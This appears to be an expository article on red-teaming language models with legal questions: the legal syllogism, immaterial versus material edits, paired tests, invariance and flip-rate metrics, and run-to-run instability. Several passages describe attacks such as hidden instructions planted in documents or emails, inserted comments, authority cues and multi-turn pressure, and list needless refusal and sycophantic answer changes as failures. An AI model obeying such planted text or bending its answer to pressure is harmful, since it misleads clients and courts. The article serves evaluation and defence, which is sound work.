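# Red-teaming language models on legal questions by changing context, framing and citations

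## What a legal answer depends on, and what a red team changes

Red-teaming a language model on legal questions means searching for inputs that make it give a wrong or unstable legal answer, to learn where and how it fails. A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text. It produces its answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. Lawyers, companies and people without a lawyer now ask these models legal questions. The answer should follow from the governing law and the facts that matter under it. In most of these tests, the red team keeps the law and those facts the same, changes something else in the input, and compares the answers.

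Red teaming is much older than language models. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used blue for the United States and red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to test the security of classified systems. AI developers took the term from computer security. NIST, the US standards institute, now officially defines it in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

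### Rule, facts and conclusion

Almost every law student learns the legal syllogism. *Legal Syllogism Prompting* (2023) illustrates it with the classic example from Aristotle's logic: all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal. In the legal version, the first statement (the major premise) is the applicable law, the second (the minor premise) is the relevant facts, and the conclusion is the judgment. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick shortened this to "Rule plus facts yields conclusion", a formula Spaak discusses in *Deduction, Legal Reasoning, and the Rule of Law*, a review of MacCormick's work. The rule can come from a statute or an earlier court decision. Extracting a rule from a precedent differs from finding a statute, but on MacCormick's account a judge applies either kind of rule to the facts in the same way.

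A tenant's deposit makes a convenient example. Suppose that a statute gives the landlord of a home 30 days to return the deposit after the tenant moves out. A tenant leaves her flat on 1 March, and the landlord returns the money on 20 April, 50 days later. The landlord was late. A red team can disturb each part of this argument separately:

| Part | In the deposit case | A disturbance that leaves the right answer as it was |
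|---|---|---|
| Rule | The landlord of a home has 30 days to return the deposit. | A provision for shops and offices, with a 60-day limit, appears beside the question as if it applied. |
| Facts | The tenant left on 1 March; the money came back on 20 April. | The same two dates stand in the middle of three pages about a broken boiler and a rude letting agent. |
| Conclusion | The landlord was late. | An added sentence reports that a retired judge thinks the landlord did nothing wrong. |

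All three changes are immaterial, meaning that they leave the governing law and the material facts as they were. A fact is material if the outcome depends on it under the governing rule. Here, the two dates and the use of the premises as a home are material. If the red team changed the flat to a shop, the 60-day limit would govern and the landlord would be in time, so a model that still found him late would be wrong. Distinguishing a material change like this from an immaterial one requires a separate test.

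Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, built a test framework on this division. They edit the major premise, the minor premise and the drawing of the conclusion one at a time, and legal experts annotated the cases so that the edits would leave the law and the facts intact. Many of the edits are commonplace, such as typing errors, a legal synonym or a wrongly retrieved statute, and a competent judge would disregard them. If the answer changes after an edit to only one part, the tester has a first indication of which step in the argument is fragile.

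The syllogism describes how someone justifies a decision, not how they reach it. In *On the Legal Syllogism*, Duarte d'Almeida (2019) explains on behalf of the view's defenders that a judge may reach a result by hunch, and that the question is whether the reasons she then gives support it. Similarly, a tester does not need to know what computation produced a model's answer. If the answer changes while the rule and the material facts stay the same, something that could not justify the answer has changed it. MacCormick also held, as Spaak recounts, that a judge must decide today's case on grounds she would accept for similar cases in future. Two versions of the deposit case that differ only in a remark about the boiler are about as similar as two cases can be.

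The syllogism cannot settle every legal question. For example, it does not determine whether the tenant "moved out" when the van left or when she handed back the keys, which is partly a question of law and partly one of fact. Legal theorists distinguish internal justification (the conclusion follows from the premises) from external justification (the premises themselves are right), and most real disputes concern the second. COHUBICOL's *Legal reasoning and interpretation*, a page from a research project on computational law, treats the syllogism as a way to test whether a legal norm applies, a test that already involves choosing and interpreting the norm. The page also describes legal reasoning as defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion that was correct until then. In the deposit case, an extra sentence might state that the tenant had agreed in writing to wait,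 which could be a defence depending on the statute. Red teams therefore do best with cases in which the law is clear and the facts are complete.

Duarte d'Almeida himself rejects the syllogism as an account of what courts do. His main example is a British election statute under which any person who fraudulently takes a ballot paper out of a polling station "shall be guilty of an offence". If X did so, it follows that X shall be guilty of an offence, but not that the court ought to find X guilty, because finding someone guilty is an action by the court and the statute's rule on ballot papers doesn't mention it. The objection is serious, but it matters much less for the tests, most of which ask the language model only for the weaker conclusion, such as which offence the facts amount to or whether the landlord was late.

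### What reaches the model besides the question

A prompt is the text that a model receives before it answers. In a chat window it may look like a single question, but in a legal product it is usually much longer and can include the developer's instructions, documents from a database, the client's email, the other side's letter and the conversation so far. Because all of this arrives as text, the model has to work out from the words that a statute outranks a stranger's opinion about it, which a lawyer sees at a glance. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account of Microsoft's work, that language models often struggle to tell system-level instructions from user data.

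The Microsoft team emulates ordinary users as well as attackers, since both can trigger the same failure. This is important in law, where most distortions can be introduced by accident or on purpose.

Retrieved documents are the clearest case. Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. Developers use it because the model's training text may be out of date or lack the relevant provision. The search can return the wrong documents by accident. The Decoder's *AI legal assistants are making mistakes in one out of six cases*, a news report on a Stanford study, mentions documents that mislead because they belong to another legal system or period. In the deposit case, this could be a neighbouring state's statute or last year's version of the right one. People can also mislead the model deliberately. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a scammer who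 emails a hidden instruction to someone whose AI assistant summarises the mail. Anyone whose documents reach a legal assistant could try the same.

Most errors in a client's account are honest. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) collects what courts and researchers have observed in the court filings of people who represent themselves: missing facts, important facts buried in a long chronological story, and popular misconceptions about the law. Someone who does not know that the date they moved out is decisive has no reason to mention it. Lou and Shin report that roughly three-quarters of the about twenty million cases a year in US state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer. Clients also slant their stories on purpose, and did so long before language models existed.

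A legal question can contain a false premise, which is an untrue statement of law or fact that the question takes for granted. For example, a tenant might ask how much compensation she can claim because her landlord missed "the 14-day deadline", when no such deadline exists. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, which describes a test of commercial legal research tools, lists false-premise questions as a separate category.

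An opponent's filing differs because its author wants to persuade. Opposing counsel choose the words, order of events and authorities that help their side, which is their job, within the rules of the profession. Framing is wording that favours one side or answer without adding a fact or a rule. A filing may also contain falsehoods, often by accident. Lou and Shin point to court papers with invented case citations, from self-represented parties who had apparently used AI and from prominent law firms. A lawyer who pastes such a filing into a model and asks for a summary or a draft reply puts its slant and any falsehoods into the prompt.

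Earlier turns of a conversation can affect the answer because a chat system normally feeds them back to the model with each new question. A mistake in the second message is therefore still in the model's input at the tenth. The user may also disagree with an answer, repeat the objection and claim expertise. Some users do this to get the answer they want, while others sincerely believe the model is wrong and are sometimes right.

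### Neither a benchmark nor a jailbreak

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, usually scored by accuracy. LegalBench covers tasks such as spotting the legal issue and applying a rule, and LEXam draws on real law-school examinations. Lou and Shin object that in such benchmarks an expert has already done much of a lawyer's work by putting the facts in a sensible order, removing the irrelevant ones and making the procedural position clear. They therefore see the score as an upper bound on how well the model will do in practice. A red team often starts from the same questions but checks whether the model's answer flips, or changes, between the original and an edited version. Two models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how often their answers flip. *Legal red teaming*, a white paper by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the same input can produce materially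 different outputs on different runs, so one changed answer proves little.

Jailbreaking aims to get output that the model should refuse to give. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes jailbreaks as prompts that get round the limits a developer has placed on a chatbot, such as restrictions on hate speech. A tenant who asks about her deposit should get an answer, and the model fails if that answer is wrong or depends on how she happened to tell the story. Some techniques serve both jailbreaking and legal red-teaming. A hidden line in a document that tells the model to acquit the defendant works like any other planted instruction, but the result is a bad verdict instead of banned content.

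DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) uses "legal red teaming" in a second sense, to mean adversarial testing for legal and compliance risk, which is the risk that an organisation's AI system exposes it to liability. Testers there check outputs on any subject against the law, whereas the tests discussed here use questions about the law.

The word "red-teaming" only partly fits these tests. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in the model, when it began as critical thinking about a whole plan and the people in it. The same criticism could be made of much of the legal work. Researchers write the edits in advance, run them automatically over hundreds or thousands of cases and count how often the model's answer changes, which is close to benchmarking with hostile questions. Others can repeat such tests, but the tests are less likely to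 find a failure that nobody had thought of, and they leave out the lawyer who might have caught the error. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) reported that few studies had tested legal models on adversarial or ambiguous input.

### The tasks

The task determines how firmly we can say that an answer is wrong. In charge prediction, the model reads the facts of a criminal case and names the offence. Hu and colleagues use Chinese cases and offer the model four charges, the correct one and three that legal professionals easily confuse with it. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, also ask the model which statutes apply and what sentence follows. Each case has a known answer, which makes scoring simple, but courts don't reach verdicts by choosing from four options.

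Bar-exam questions (from the examination lawyers take before they may practise) and law-school questions have similar strengths. Both are designed to have one best answer and to supply every fact it needs. In tasks on reading statutes and contracts, the model must decide whether a clause covers a situation or what it obliges a party to do. The prompt usually includes the governing text, so the tester controls the rule as well as the facts.

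Client advice is harder to score. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models*, describe legal reasoning as a syllogism in which the lawyer finds the rule in statutes or precedents and takes the facts from the client's question. Either can be incomplete, and sometimes the best reply is to ask for a missing fact, such as a date. Regulatory compliance raises the same difficulty. A company describes a product or practice and asks whether the rules permit it. Several sets of rules may apply at once, they change often, and the company supplying the facts would like the answer to be yes.

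### The order of the tests

For all these tasks, the tests can be ordered by the part of the syllogism they target, and Chen and colleagues arrange theirs in much this way. Tests on the rule give the model inapplicable statutes, invented authorities or irrelevant retrieved provisions. Tests on the facts reword them, surround them with detail, or alter legally irrelevant personal attributes. Tests on the conclusion keep the rule and the facts the same but push for a particular result, through loaded wording or an authority cue, which is a statement that a judge, lawyer or other expert holds a view, given without legal reasons. Pressure over several turns belongs in this group, since the user again pushes for a result without changing either premise. In the last group, the model should change its answer, because the tester has changed a material fact, such as the defendant's intent or the amount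 stolen.

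## Telling a manipulation from a genuine change in the case

A model is sometimes right to change its answer after an edit. In the deposit case, for example, the landlord is in time if the flat becomes a shop. To tell a justified change from a manipulated answer, the tester has to know the correct answer both before and after the edit.

### The paired test

Chen and colleagues build their evaluation on this comparison. A model f answers the original case x, which gives f(x), and then answers the case after an edit τ, which gives f(τ(x)). The tester asks whether the law justifies any change in the answer. The law never justifies a different answer after an immaterial edit, so f(τ(x)) should equal f(x). After a material edit there is a new correct answer, y_τ, and f(τ(x)) should equal that.

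Three of their five families of immaterial change each target one part of the legal syllogism. They alter the rule (for instance, by giving the wrong name for the charge), the facts (by adding confusing but irrelevant details) or the conclusion (by adding unrelated past behaviour or a planted instruction). The other two families are fairness edits, which change attributes that should not affect the judgment, such as the defendant's gender, wealth or household registration (the Chinese record of where a person officially lives), or the level of the court, and surface edits, which rephrase or reorder the story.

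Four kinds of material change to a case should change the model's answer. The tester can alter an element of the offence, such as the conduct, the amount or the harm, or the defendant's state of mind, for instance from intent to negligence. The tester can also add or remove an exception or condition, such as self-defence, surrender to the police or repeat offending. Finally, the tester can change the facts so that a similar offence applies, such as fraud instead of theft.

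An edit's category doesn't determine whether the correct answer changes. In the 296 pairs that Chen and colleagues break down by category, the correct answer changed in 55% of the pairs labelled "noise", 42% of those with changes of expression, and 50% of those with edits to the amount, which sound more serious. One likely reason is that a single pair can combine several edits. Their example record adds a go-between, a corrupt purpose and a voluntary surrender to the same bribery case. Another is that a new amount matters only if it crosses a threshold. The label for whether the answer changes therefore has to come from applying the law to each edited case.

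### One theft, six edits

Suppose a criminal code contains two offences. Taking someone else's property without the owner's consent, meaning to keep it, is theft if the property is worth 1,000 euros or more. Below that value, it is petty taking, which carries only a fine. A man takes a bicycle worth 1,400 euros from a courtyard without the owner's consent and keeps it. The correct answer is theft.

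| Edit | What the tester changes | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The man "removed" the bicycle "without the owner's agreement". | Theft | Every element is still present, in other words. |
| Sympathetic wording | "The unfortunate man did no more than wheel away a bicycle." | Theft | The sentence adds no fact, and pity is not part of either offence. |
| Inapplicable statute | A provision on taking motor vehicles, with a 5,000-euro threshold, appears beside the question. | Theft | A bicycle is not a motor vehicle. |
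| Judge's opinion | "A retired judge regards this as a petty matter." | Theft | The judge gives no legal reason and is not ruling on the case. |
| New amount | The bicycle is worth 600 euros. | Petty taking | The value is now below 1,000 euros. |
| Owner's consent | The owner had told the man beforehand that he could have the bicycle. | No offence | Both offences require a taking without consent. |

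A small drafting slip can turn a manipulation into a genuine change in the case, or the reverse. If the paraphrase says the man "borrowed" the bicycle, he may no longer have meant to keep it. If the sympathetic version says he thought someone had thrown it away, that adds a new fact about his state of mind. Conversely, changing the bicycle's value to 1,200 euros alters a material fact, but the answer is still theft.

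Similar wording is poor evidence that an edit is immaterial. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, each meant to reverse or alter the legal effect. Replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), for example, turns a duty into a discretion. The edited sentences had an average overlap of 0.93 with the originals, where 1 means the same words. The edits also changed the scores on seven common automatic measures of similarity in meaning by only 2 to 4% of the gap between the scores for an identical sentence and an unrelated one. A tester who used such a measure to approve paraphrases would let most of these edits through.

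A measure of whether each sentence logically implies the other did much better, at 67%, although Baral cautions that such measures are trained on similar contrasts. A language model that followed a lawyers' marking scheme still gave the altered clauses 6.7 points out of 10 for preserving the legal meaning. Baral assigned the labels by definition and did not have lawyers rate the edits. That is easy to defend for edits involving "must" and "may", but harder for some of the other edits.

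### What the two formulas measure

Chen and colleagues turn the paired test into two scores:

Inv(f) = E[ 1{ f(x) = f(τ(x)) } ]

Align(f) = E[ 1{ f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x) } ]

The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over all pairs. Invariance, the upper formula, uses only the immaterial changes. Change alignment, the lower one, uses only the material changes. Suppose a model answers "theft" to the original case and to the first three edits in the table but switches to "petty taking" after the judge's opinion. Its invariance is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. A model that answered "theft" to everything would have perfect invariance and an alignment of zero, so neither score is very informative alone.

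The Alignment formula as printed leaves out y_τ, so any changed answer counts, even a wrong one. If the model answers "no offence" for the 600-euro bicycle and "petty taking" for the bicycle that the owner gave away, it scores a perfect 1 because it changed its answer both times, although both answers are wrong. The formula can also penalise a correct answer. If a model wrongly found no offence in the original case and gives the same answer once the owner has consented, its second answer is correct but scores 0.

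The appendix on metric definitions only partly fixes this. It points to a table that defines change alignment as an "average score" on material changes but gives no formula for the score. The same table defines a separate measure, statute correctness, as an exact match between the statutes the model names and those that apply after the edit. According to the description of the experiments, the researchers also scored predictions against the statutes that apply after the edit. Their reported alignment figures may therefore not come from the printed formula. Statute correctness is the safer measure because both wrong answers about the bicycle would fail it.

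Changing the governing rule does not always change the correct verdict. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) keeps the facts of a case fixed and changes the authority. In one example, the model decides the same facts under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (private and family life) and then under Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment). If the facts violate both articles or neither, the verdict should stay the same, so an unchanged verdict does not show whether the model took the new authority into account. The study therefore treats the count of changed verdicts over the whole sample as only descriptive, and relies on a subset in which the correct answers under the two authorities differ.

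### Flips that new facts may justify

In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) define manipulation by its source. They study models that return only a probability, an option or a score, which software can act on directly, for example by sending a customer's complaint to the right team. The input is a record of the case followed by entries from other people. Some sources, such as a designated reviewer, have authority to change the facts, while others, such as an anonymous commenter, do not.

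In their notation, the correct decision is D* = R(F), the rule R applied to the facts F. They call a change of decision legitimate if and only if it can be traced to an authorised source changing the facts. Every other change is a manipulation, even if the text that caused it is true and persuasive.

With this definition, the tester doesn't have to judge the new answer. If the outside comments add no fact, F and R stay the same, and so does D*, so a model that was right before the comments and then changed its decision must now be wrong. Wang and colleagues count a fact about the case as new if the record neither states nor strictly implies it. Commenters may use general knowledge and interpret the facts already in the record, but they may not contradict the record, rewrite the question, dictate an answer or claim official status. In one example, two comments presented the phrase "best enjoyed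 by frat boys", from a sarcastic film review, as praise, and the model's rating of the review moved from negative to neutral.

JevOut is an earlier attack that inserts sentences into the record and lets its writing model invent specific facts. In the paper's rerun, it changed 125 of 221 correct answers. An independent check found new facts in 99 of those 125 successes, and only 24 met all of the check's criteria. In many of the 99, the model under attack may have been right to change its answer, as it would be if someone added that the bicycle's owner had consented. On the one dataset where both attacks started from identical inputs, the paper's own attack succeeded 44 times and JevOut 40 times, but 40 of the paper's successes passed the check, compared with 2 of JevOut's.

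Wang and colleagues used three safeguards against comments that introduced new facts. During the attack, a language model screened every comment and rejected any that added a claim about the case. This checker saw the record, the question and the comments, but not the correct answer, the aim of the attack or how a comment affected the target. The attack therefore could not steer it towards approving whatever worked. Afterwards, a different language model that had played no part in the attack rechecked all 75 successes and passed 65. The researchers also tested both checkers on 30 comments with known labels. Both caught all 20 violations, and the first checker wrongly rejected three of the ten acceptable comments.

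In a blinded audit, two graduate students examined 30 randomly chosen successes from each attack. Both students flagged a new fact in 17 of the 30 JevOut successes and in none of the 30 from the paper's own attack. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

None of the datasets covers law. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, MuSR has reasoning problems set in long stories, and SST-5 has film reviews to rate. We therefore cannot use the attacks' success rates on these datasets to predict how often they would succeed on legal questions. The audit method is easier to transfer, since anyone who adds text to a legal case can check whether the added text contains a new fact.

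Even so, the audit leaves out whether the added text would change the correct decision, which is what matters most in law. The same two students could agree on whether a fact was new, but they hardly agreed on this question. Their kappa was only 0.08, and it rose to 0.14 after the researchers clarified the instructions and had them judge again.

### Cases that do not sort neatly

Some facts are material to one question and immaterial to another. If the man who took the bicycle went to prison for theft two years ago, that doesn't make the present taking a theft, but it may well increase the sentence. Chen and colleagues treat "prior unrelated behaviour" as immaterial and repeat offending as material, and both labels can be right if the tester specifies which output they apply to. Their protocol compares the verdict, the applicable statutes and the sentence separately. This is useful in the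 example record with the bribery case, where the defendant's surrender brings in Article 67 of the Chinese Criminal Law, which allows a lighter punishment. The correct list of statutes therefore changes, even though surrender is not an element of bribery.

The kind of record matters too. In an example from the same paper, the case text says that a drug seller had been through administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment. The language models that extract the facts recorded these as previous convictions. The system, which checks statutes with a logic solver, then applied the article on repeat offenders, which requires an earlier criminal sentence in the paper's encoding. The history as stated was arguably immaterial to that article, but a small change in its description made it material.

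Precedent should count as authority. The retired judge's remark in the table carries no weight, but a similar sentence in a judgment of the country's highest court can be law. Suppose the bicycle costs 1,400 euros new and would sell for 900, and the code does not specify which figure is its value. A binding ruling that value means resale price makes the case petty taking. If the ruling already existed when the model answered the original question, the model's answer was wrong, and showing it the ruling corrects the mistake without changing the law. The governing law does change if the tester stipulates that the court has only now decided the point.

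To label such an edit, the tester must know whether the ruling binds the court in question, whether a later one has replaced it and whether its facts are close enough to those of the case. Chen and colleagues formalise only statutes and leave case law to future work. Deciding whether a precedent governs the next case is much harder than recognising that a judge relies on one, which people can usually do. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), annotators who marked types of argument in court decisions had an agreement score of about 0.95 for arguments from case law, where 1 is perfect.

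A definition based on sources handles counsel's argument less well. Suppose that, in the version with the owner's consent, the model still answers "theft" because the man paid nothing. Defence counsel points out that the code requires a taking without consent and does not mention payment. The model should then change its answer, even though counsel has added no fact and has an interest in the outcome. The definition used by Wang and colleagues would class this as manipulation, since no authorised source has changed the facts. Their experiments avoid the problem by attacking only questions that the model had answered correctly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence against manipulation, which lets only authorised entries change a decision, also holds back comments that point out an error, and they suggest passing these to an authorised reviewer.

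That may suit a complaints desk, but a court has to hear both sides on the law. Some comments in the experiments resemble legal argument. One commenter argued about the scope of a rule, as lawyers do, reasoning that because the rules focused on registration and insurance, a US licence alone did not meet the requirements for driving. If such a comment flips the model's answer, the flip is a manipulation under the definition because the commenter has no authority to change the facts. We know the flip is also an error only because the dataset supplies the correct answer, which the model had given before it read the comment. A legal red team should therefore separate the cases that the model first answered correctly from those it got wrong. In the second group, a flip may mean that a sound legal argument corrected the model's mistake.

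Materiality also varies by jurisdiction. In a neighbouring country with a threshold of 2,000 euros, taking the 1,400-euro bicycle would be petty taking from the start, and reducing its value to 600 would change nothing. In a country with no threshold, the value might affect only the sentence. Chen and colleagues label their pairs under Chinese criminal law, so a tester elsewhere would have to recheck the labels. The problem is worse when a prompt does not name the jurisdiction, because a model could assume another country's law, answer correctly under it, and still be marked wrong.

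Some rules have no single correct application, even within one jurisdiction. Suppose the bicycle had stood beside the rubbish bins for five months with two flat tyres. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether it was still someone else's property. General terms are open to dispute at the edges, which legal philosophers call "open texture". *Closing the Loop* (2026), a proposal to train legal AI with formally verified law, concedes that an open-textured argument may be impossible to prove or disprove, and that there may not even be one correct way to formalise it. In such cases a checker could still verify the structure of the analysis: whether it covers every required factor, in the right order, with valid steps between them.

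The paired test can still be used without a known correct answer, but it is weaker because the tester cannot call either result wrong. The tester can still object if a remark about the owner's rudeness moves the model from one defensible answer to the other, because that remark supports neither. A good argument about abandonment can justify such a change, because it gives the model a reason to prefer one answer.

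### How far lawyers agree on what matters

*From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023) comes close to measuring agreement on materiality directly. Two experts in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article that the applicant had invoked, they predicted the outcome and highlighted the words they thought made it more likely. Over 76 combinations of case and article, their mean kappa was 0.24. The highest was 0.56, and three were below zero.

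Word-by-word comparison is a strict measure of agreement, because two lawyers who rely on the same event may highlight different sentences about it. But the experts also disagreed for reasons that would affect a red team. The convention is deliberately abstract, so several lines of legal reasoning can lead to the same outcome. Most of the disagreement, however, came from missing legal context. The experts knew which article was at issue but often didn't know which part of it, or whether the allegation was main or subsidiary. A tester can supply that information by stating the exact rule.

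Xu and colleagues also point out that the facts section of such a judgment is not neutral, because the court registrar who writes it chooses and frames what the parties presented. When a red team compares a slanted version with the original, the original may therefore also be slanted.

*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) reported only slightly better agreement, on a task closer to matching facts with rules. Legally trained annotators decided whether passages in French court decisions implicitly relied on a legal provision. The two main annotators agreed on 66.6% of passages, a kappa of 0.33. The study compares the disputed passages to legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's "penumbra", the borderline cases around a concept's clear core.

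Lawyers can also agree with one another and be wrong. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), lawyers worked on a contract for bottles, and those who got it wrong tended to choose the same answer, that the manufacturer could recover only for signed purchase orders. That arrangement is common and sensible, but these parties had tied the obligation to forecasts. Expert reviewers could likewise assume the standard term and label an unusual edit to a contract immaterial.

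Labelling is easier when the question is narrower. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built CAIL-MC, a contrast set of 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases covering 261 charges. The two versions of each case are as alike as possible except for one decisive condition. The facts establish the charge in one version but not in the other, for example because the defendant acted in self-defence or was too young to be criminally responsible. A separate part of the benchmark removes details that the charge doesn't require, so the answer should stay the same.

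A language model drafted the changed versions under rules familiar to criminal lawyers. In a self-defence case, the attack has to be under way when the defendant acts, and no later event can undo a completed offence. So the man who took the bicycle would still be guilty of theft if its owner forgave him a week later. The drafts also could not contain phrases such as "not guilty", which would have revealed the answer.

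Eight master's students specialising in criminal law reviewed the 12,564 pairs that remained after automatic checks, with two students judging each pair independently. They agreed on whether to keep or discard 11,072 pairs (88%), and a law professor decided the other 1,492. The reviewers kept the great majority of pairs and would often have agreed by chance, so the 88% is less of an improvement on the results from the European court than it looks. The published counts imply a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of little more than 0.5 at best.

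The review discarded 1,086 pairs. In some, the new fact contradicted the original story. In others, it excused one criminal act but left another that was enough for the charge. For example, if the man had taken two bicycles, each worth 1,400 euros, and the owner had let him take only one, the correct answer would still be theft.

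## What counts as a failure, and how it is measured

Once the tester knows the correct answer before and after an edit, they still have to decide which faults to count and how to turn the count into a rate. These choices can make the same set of answers look fairly robust or quite fragile.

### Eight kinds of failure

Most tests count changed verdicts, because these are easiest to score. Several other failures can leave the verdict unchanged. The examples below use the deposit and bicycle cases.

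| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Changed verdict | The tenant mentions that the landlord is a kind old man, and the model now finds that he paid in time. |
| Wrong provision | The model finds the landlord late, but under the section on rent arrears. |
| Acceptance of a false authority | The landlord's letter cites an invented judgment that allows 60 days, and the model applies it. |
| Misgrounding | The model cites the real deposit statute for a right to double compensation that the statute does not contain. |
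| One-sided advice | The model assures the tenant that she will win and leaves out that her written agreement to wait could be a defence. |
| Needless refusal | The tenant supplies the statute and both dates, and the model only tells her to see a lawyer. |
| Unchanged verdict on altered reasoning | The model still answers "theft", but now because the man has an earlier conviction. |
| Failure to update | The owner had told the man he could have the bicycle, and the model still answers "theft". |

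Courts have sanctioned lawyers and self-represented litigants for citing authorities that do not exist and for citing real ones that do not support the point. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) refers to a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

Refusals should be counted separately, because a model that declines every question never accepts a false authority and would rank first on a test that measures only that. But a request for a missing date should not count as a refusal.

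Automatic scoring usually checks only the result, so it can easily miss altered reasoning. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) asked 20 model set-ups to decide hard appeal cases and to put the winning party's name on the last line. They noticed that the name occasionally contradicted the reasoning above it, but they still scored the last line because the alternative was to reread 24,000 answers.

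### From answers to rates

Hu and colleagues, whose edits target each part of the syllogism in turn, report three figures. Their original accuracy is the share of correct answers before the edit, and accuracy under attack is the share afterwards. The performance drop ratio compares the two:

Performance drop ratio = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ original accuracy)

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. If the aim is any wrong answer, and the tester attacks only cases the model first got right, this rate equals the flip rate among initially correct answers. But a tester could instead divide by all cases, or count only one particular wrong answer, so the rate is hard to interpret unless the study states its denominator and the attacker's aim. Some studies add indices for a single kind of attack, such as grounding and citation indices for altered law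 or a Legal Sycophancy Index for pressure over several turns.

Suppose a model answers 200 cases and gets 140 right. After an immaterial edit, it gets 35 of those 140 wrong and 14 of the other 60 right.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 140 ÷ 200 | 70% |
| Accuracy under attack | (140 − 35 + 14) ÷ 200 | 59.5% |
| Performance drop ratio | 1 − 119 ÷ 140 | 15% |
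| Flip rate among initially correct answers | 35 ÷ 140 | 25% |

The drop ratio is lower than the flip rate because the 14 gains cancel 14 of the losses. With 35 gains it would be zero, even though a quarter of the correct answers had still flipped. Cancelling losses this way is a poor measure in law, because a corrected answer for one client doesn't help another client who now gets the wrong advice. The gains aren't reassuring either, since an immaterial edit gives no legal reason for the answer to change.

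The tester then sends the 200 original prompts again, and 14 of the 140 answers that were correct the first time (10%) are now wrong. The edit therefore accounts for about 21 of the 35 flips, or 15 of the 25 percentage points. The tester can't tell from this subtraction which flips the edit caused, because the 14 answers lost in the rerun may not be among the 35.

The model will almost certainly get some of the 140 cases wrong on a second run, even if the tester changes nothing. If it answers a particular case correctly six times out of ten, that case has a good chance of entering the group and then a 40% chance of dropping out. Unless the tester also reruns the unedited cases, the flip rate counts all of these errors as if the edit had caused them.

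Accuracy can stay the same between runs even when individual answers change. If the rerun loses 14 correct answers and gains 14 others, accuracy stays at 70% although 28 answers have changed. *LAMUS* (2026), a study of classifying arguments in US court decisions, ran the same task ten times with an older open model, and accuracy stayed between 73.7% and 75.6%. This is good evidence that overall accuracy is reproducible, but it doesn't show how many individual labels changed.

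### How often answers change on their own

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured how often models contradict themselves when asked the same legal question repeatedly. They took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, had a model summarise the facts and each side's best arguments, and changed the names. They asked each of three models 20 times which side should win each case, with the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at 0. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument.

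These models date from 2024 and the questions were deliberately hard, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would handle a clear case. They also don't show how many answers would change on a single rerun. A question counts as unstable even if 19 of its 20 runs agree, and in that case two runs picked at random would differ only one time in ten.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests newer models on eligibility and insurance rules with nested exceptions, and their results still vary. In one case with two separate routes to an exemption, GPT-5.4 was right on every run and GPT-5-mini was right on one run in three, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong answer every time. Suttle and Lillis raise a related worry that some models that seem hard to persuade may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one, and may decide by something irrelevant, such as which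 side's argument came first.

Several results in *Confidently Wrong* did not recur six weeks later with the same prompt and test code. A provider may change the model between runs, so the rerun should happen at the same time as the attack. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), which tests models that label content as safe or unsafe, collected fresh reruns at the same time for this reason.

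The control matters much more in some studies than in others, at least outside law. In one of the tests in *MAWILE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna graded other models' work. It changed 2.3% of its judgments on identical input and 6.0% after edits that preserved the meaning, so more than a third of the second figure might have occurred without the edits. By contrast, *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) found that attempts to influence models' triage choices shifted those choices by 15.0 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 points between two plain runs.

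It is best to report how often a model agrees with itself on identical prompts and on reworded prompts, as well as the difference between the two rates. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared 25 model graders. A grader running inside agent software looked less sensitive to rewording than the same model called directly, but only because it agreed with itself much less on identical prompts.

In a conversation, the control has to match the attack closely. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replay a question, the model's answer and a user's objection, and then ask for the answer again. The control deletes the objection but still asks the model to answer again, which may be enough to change some answers. In part of their arithmetic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in the control.

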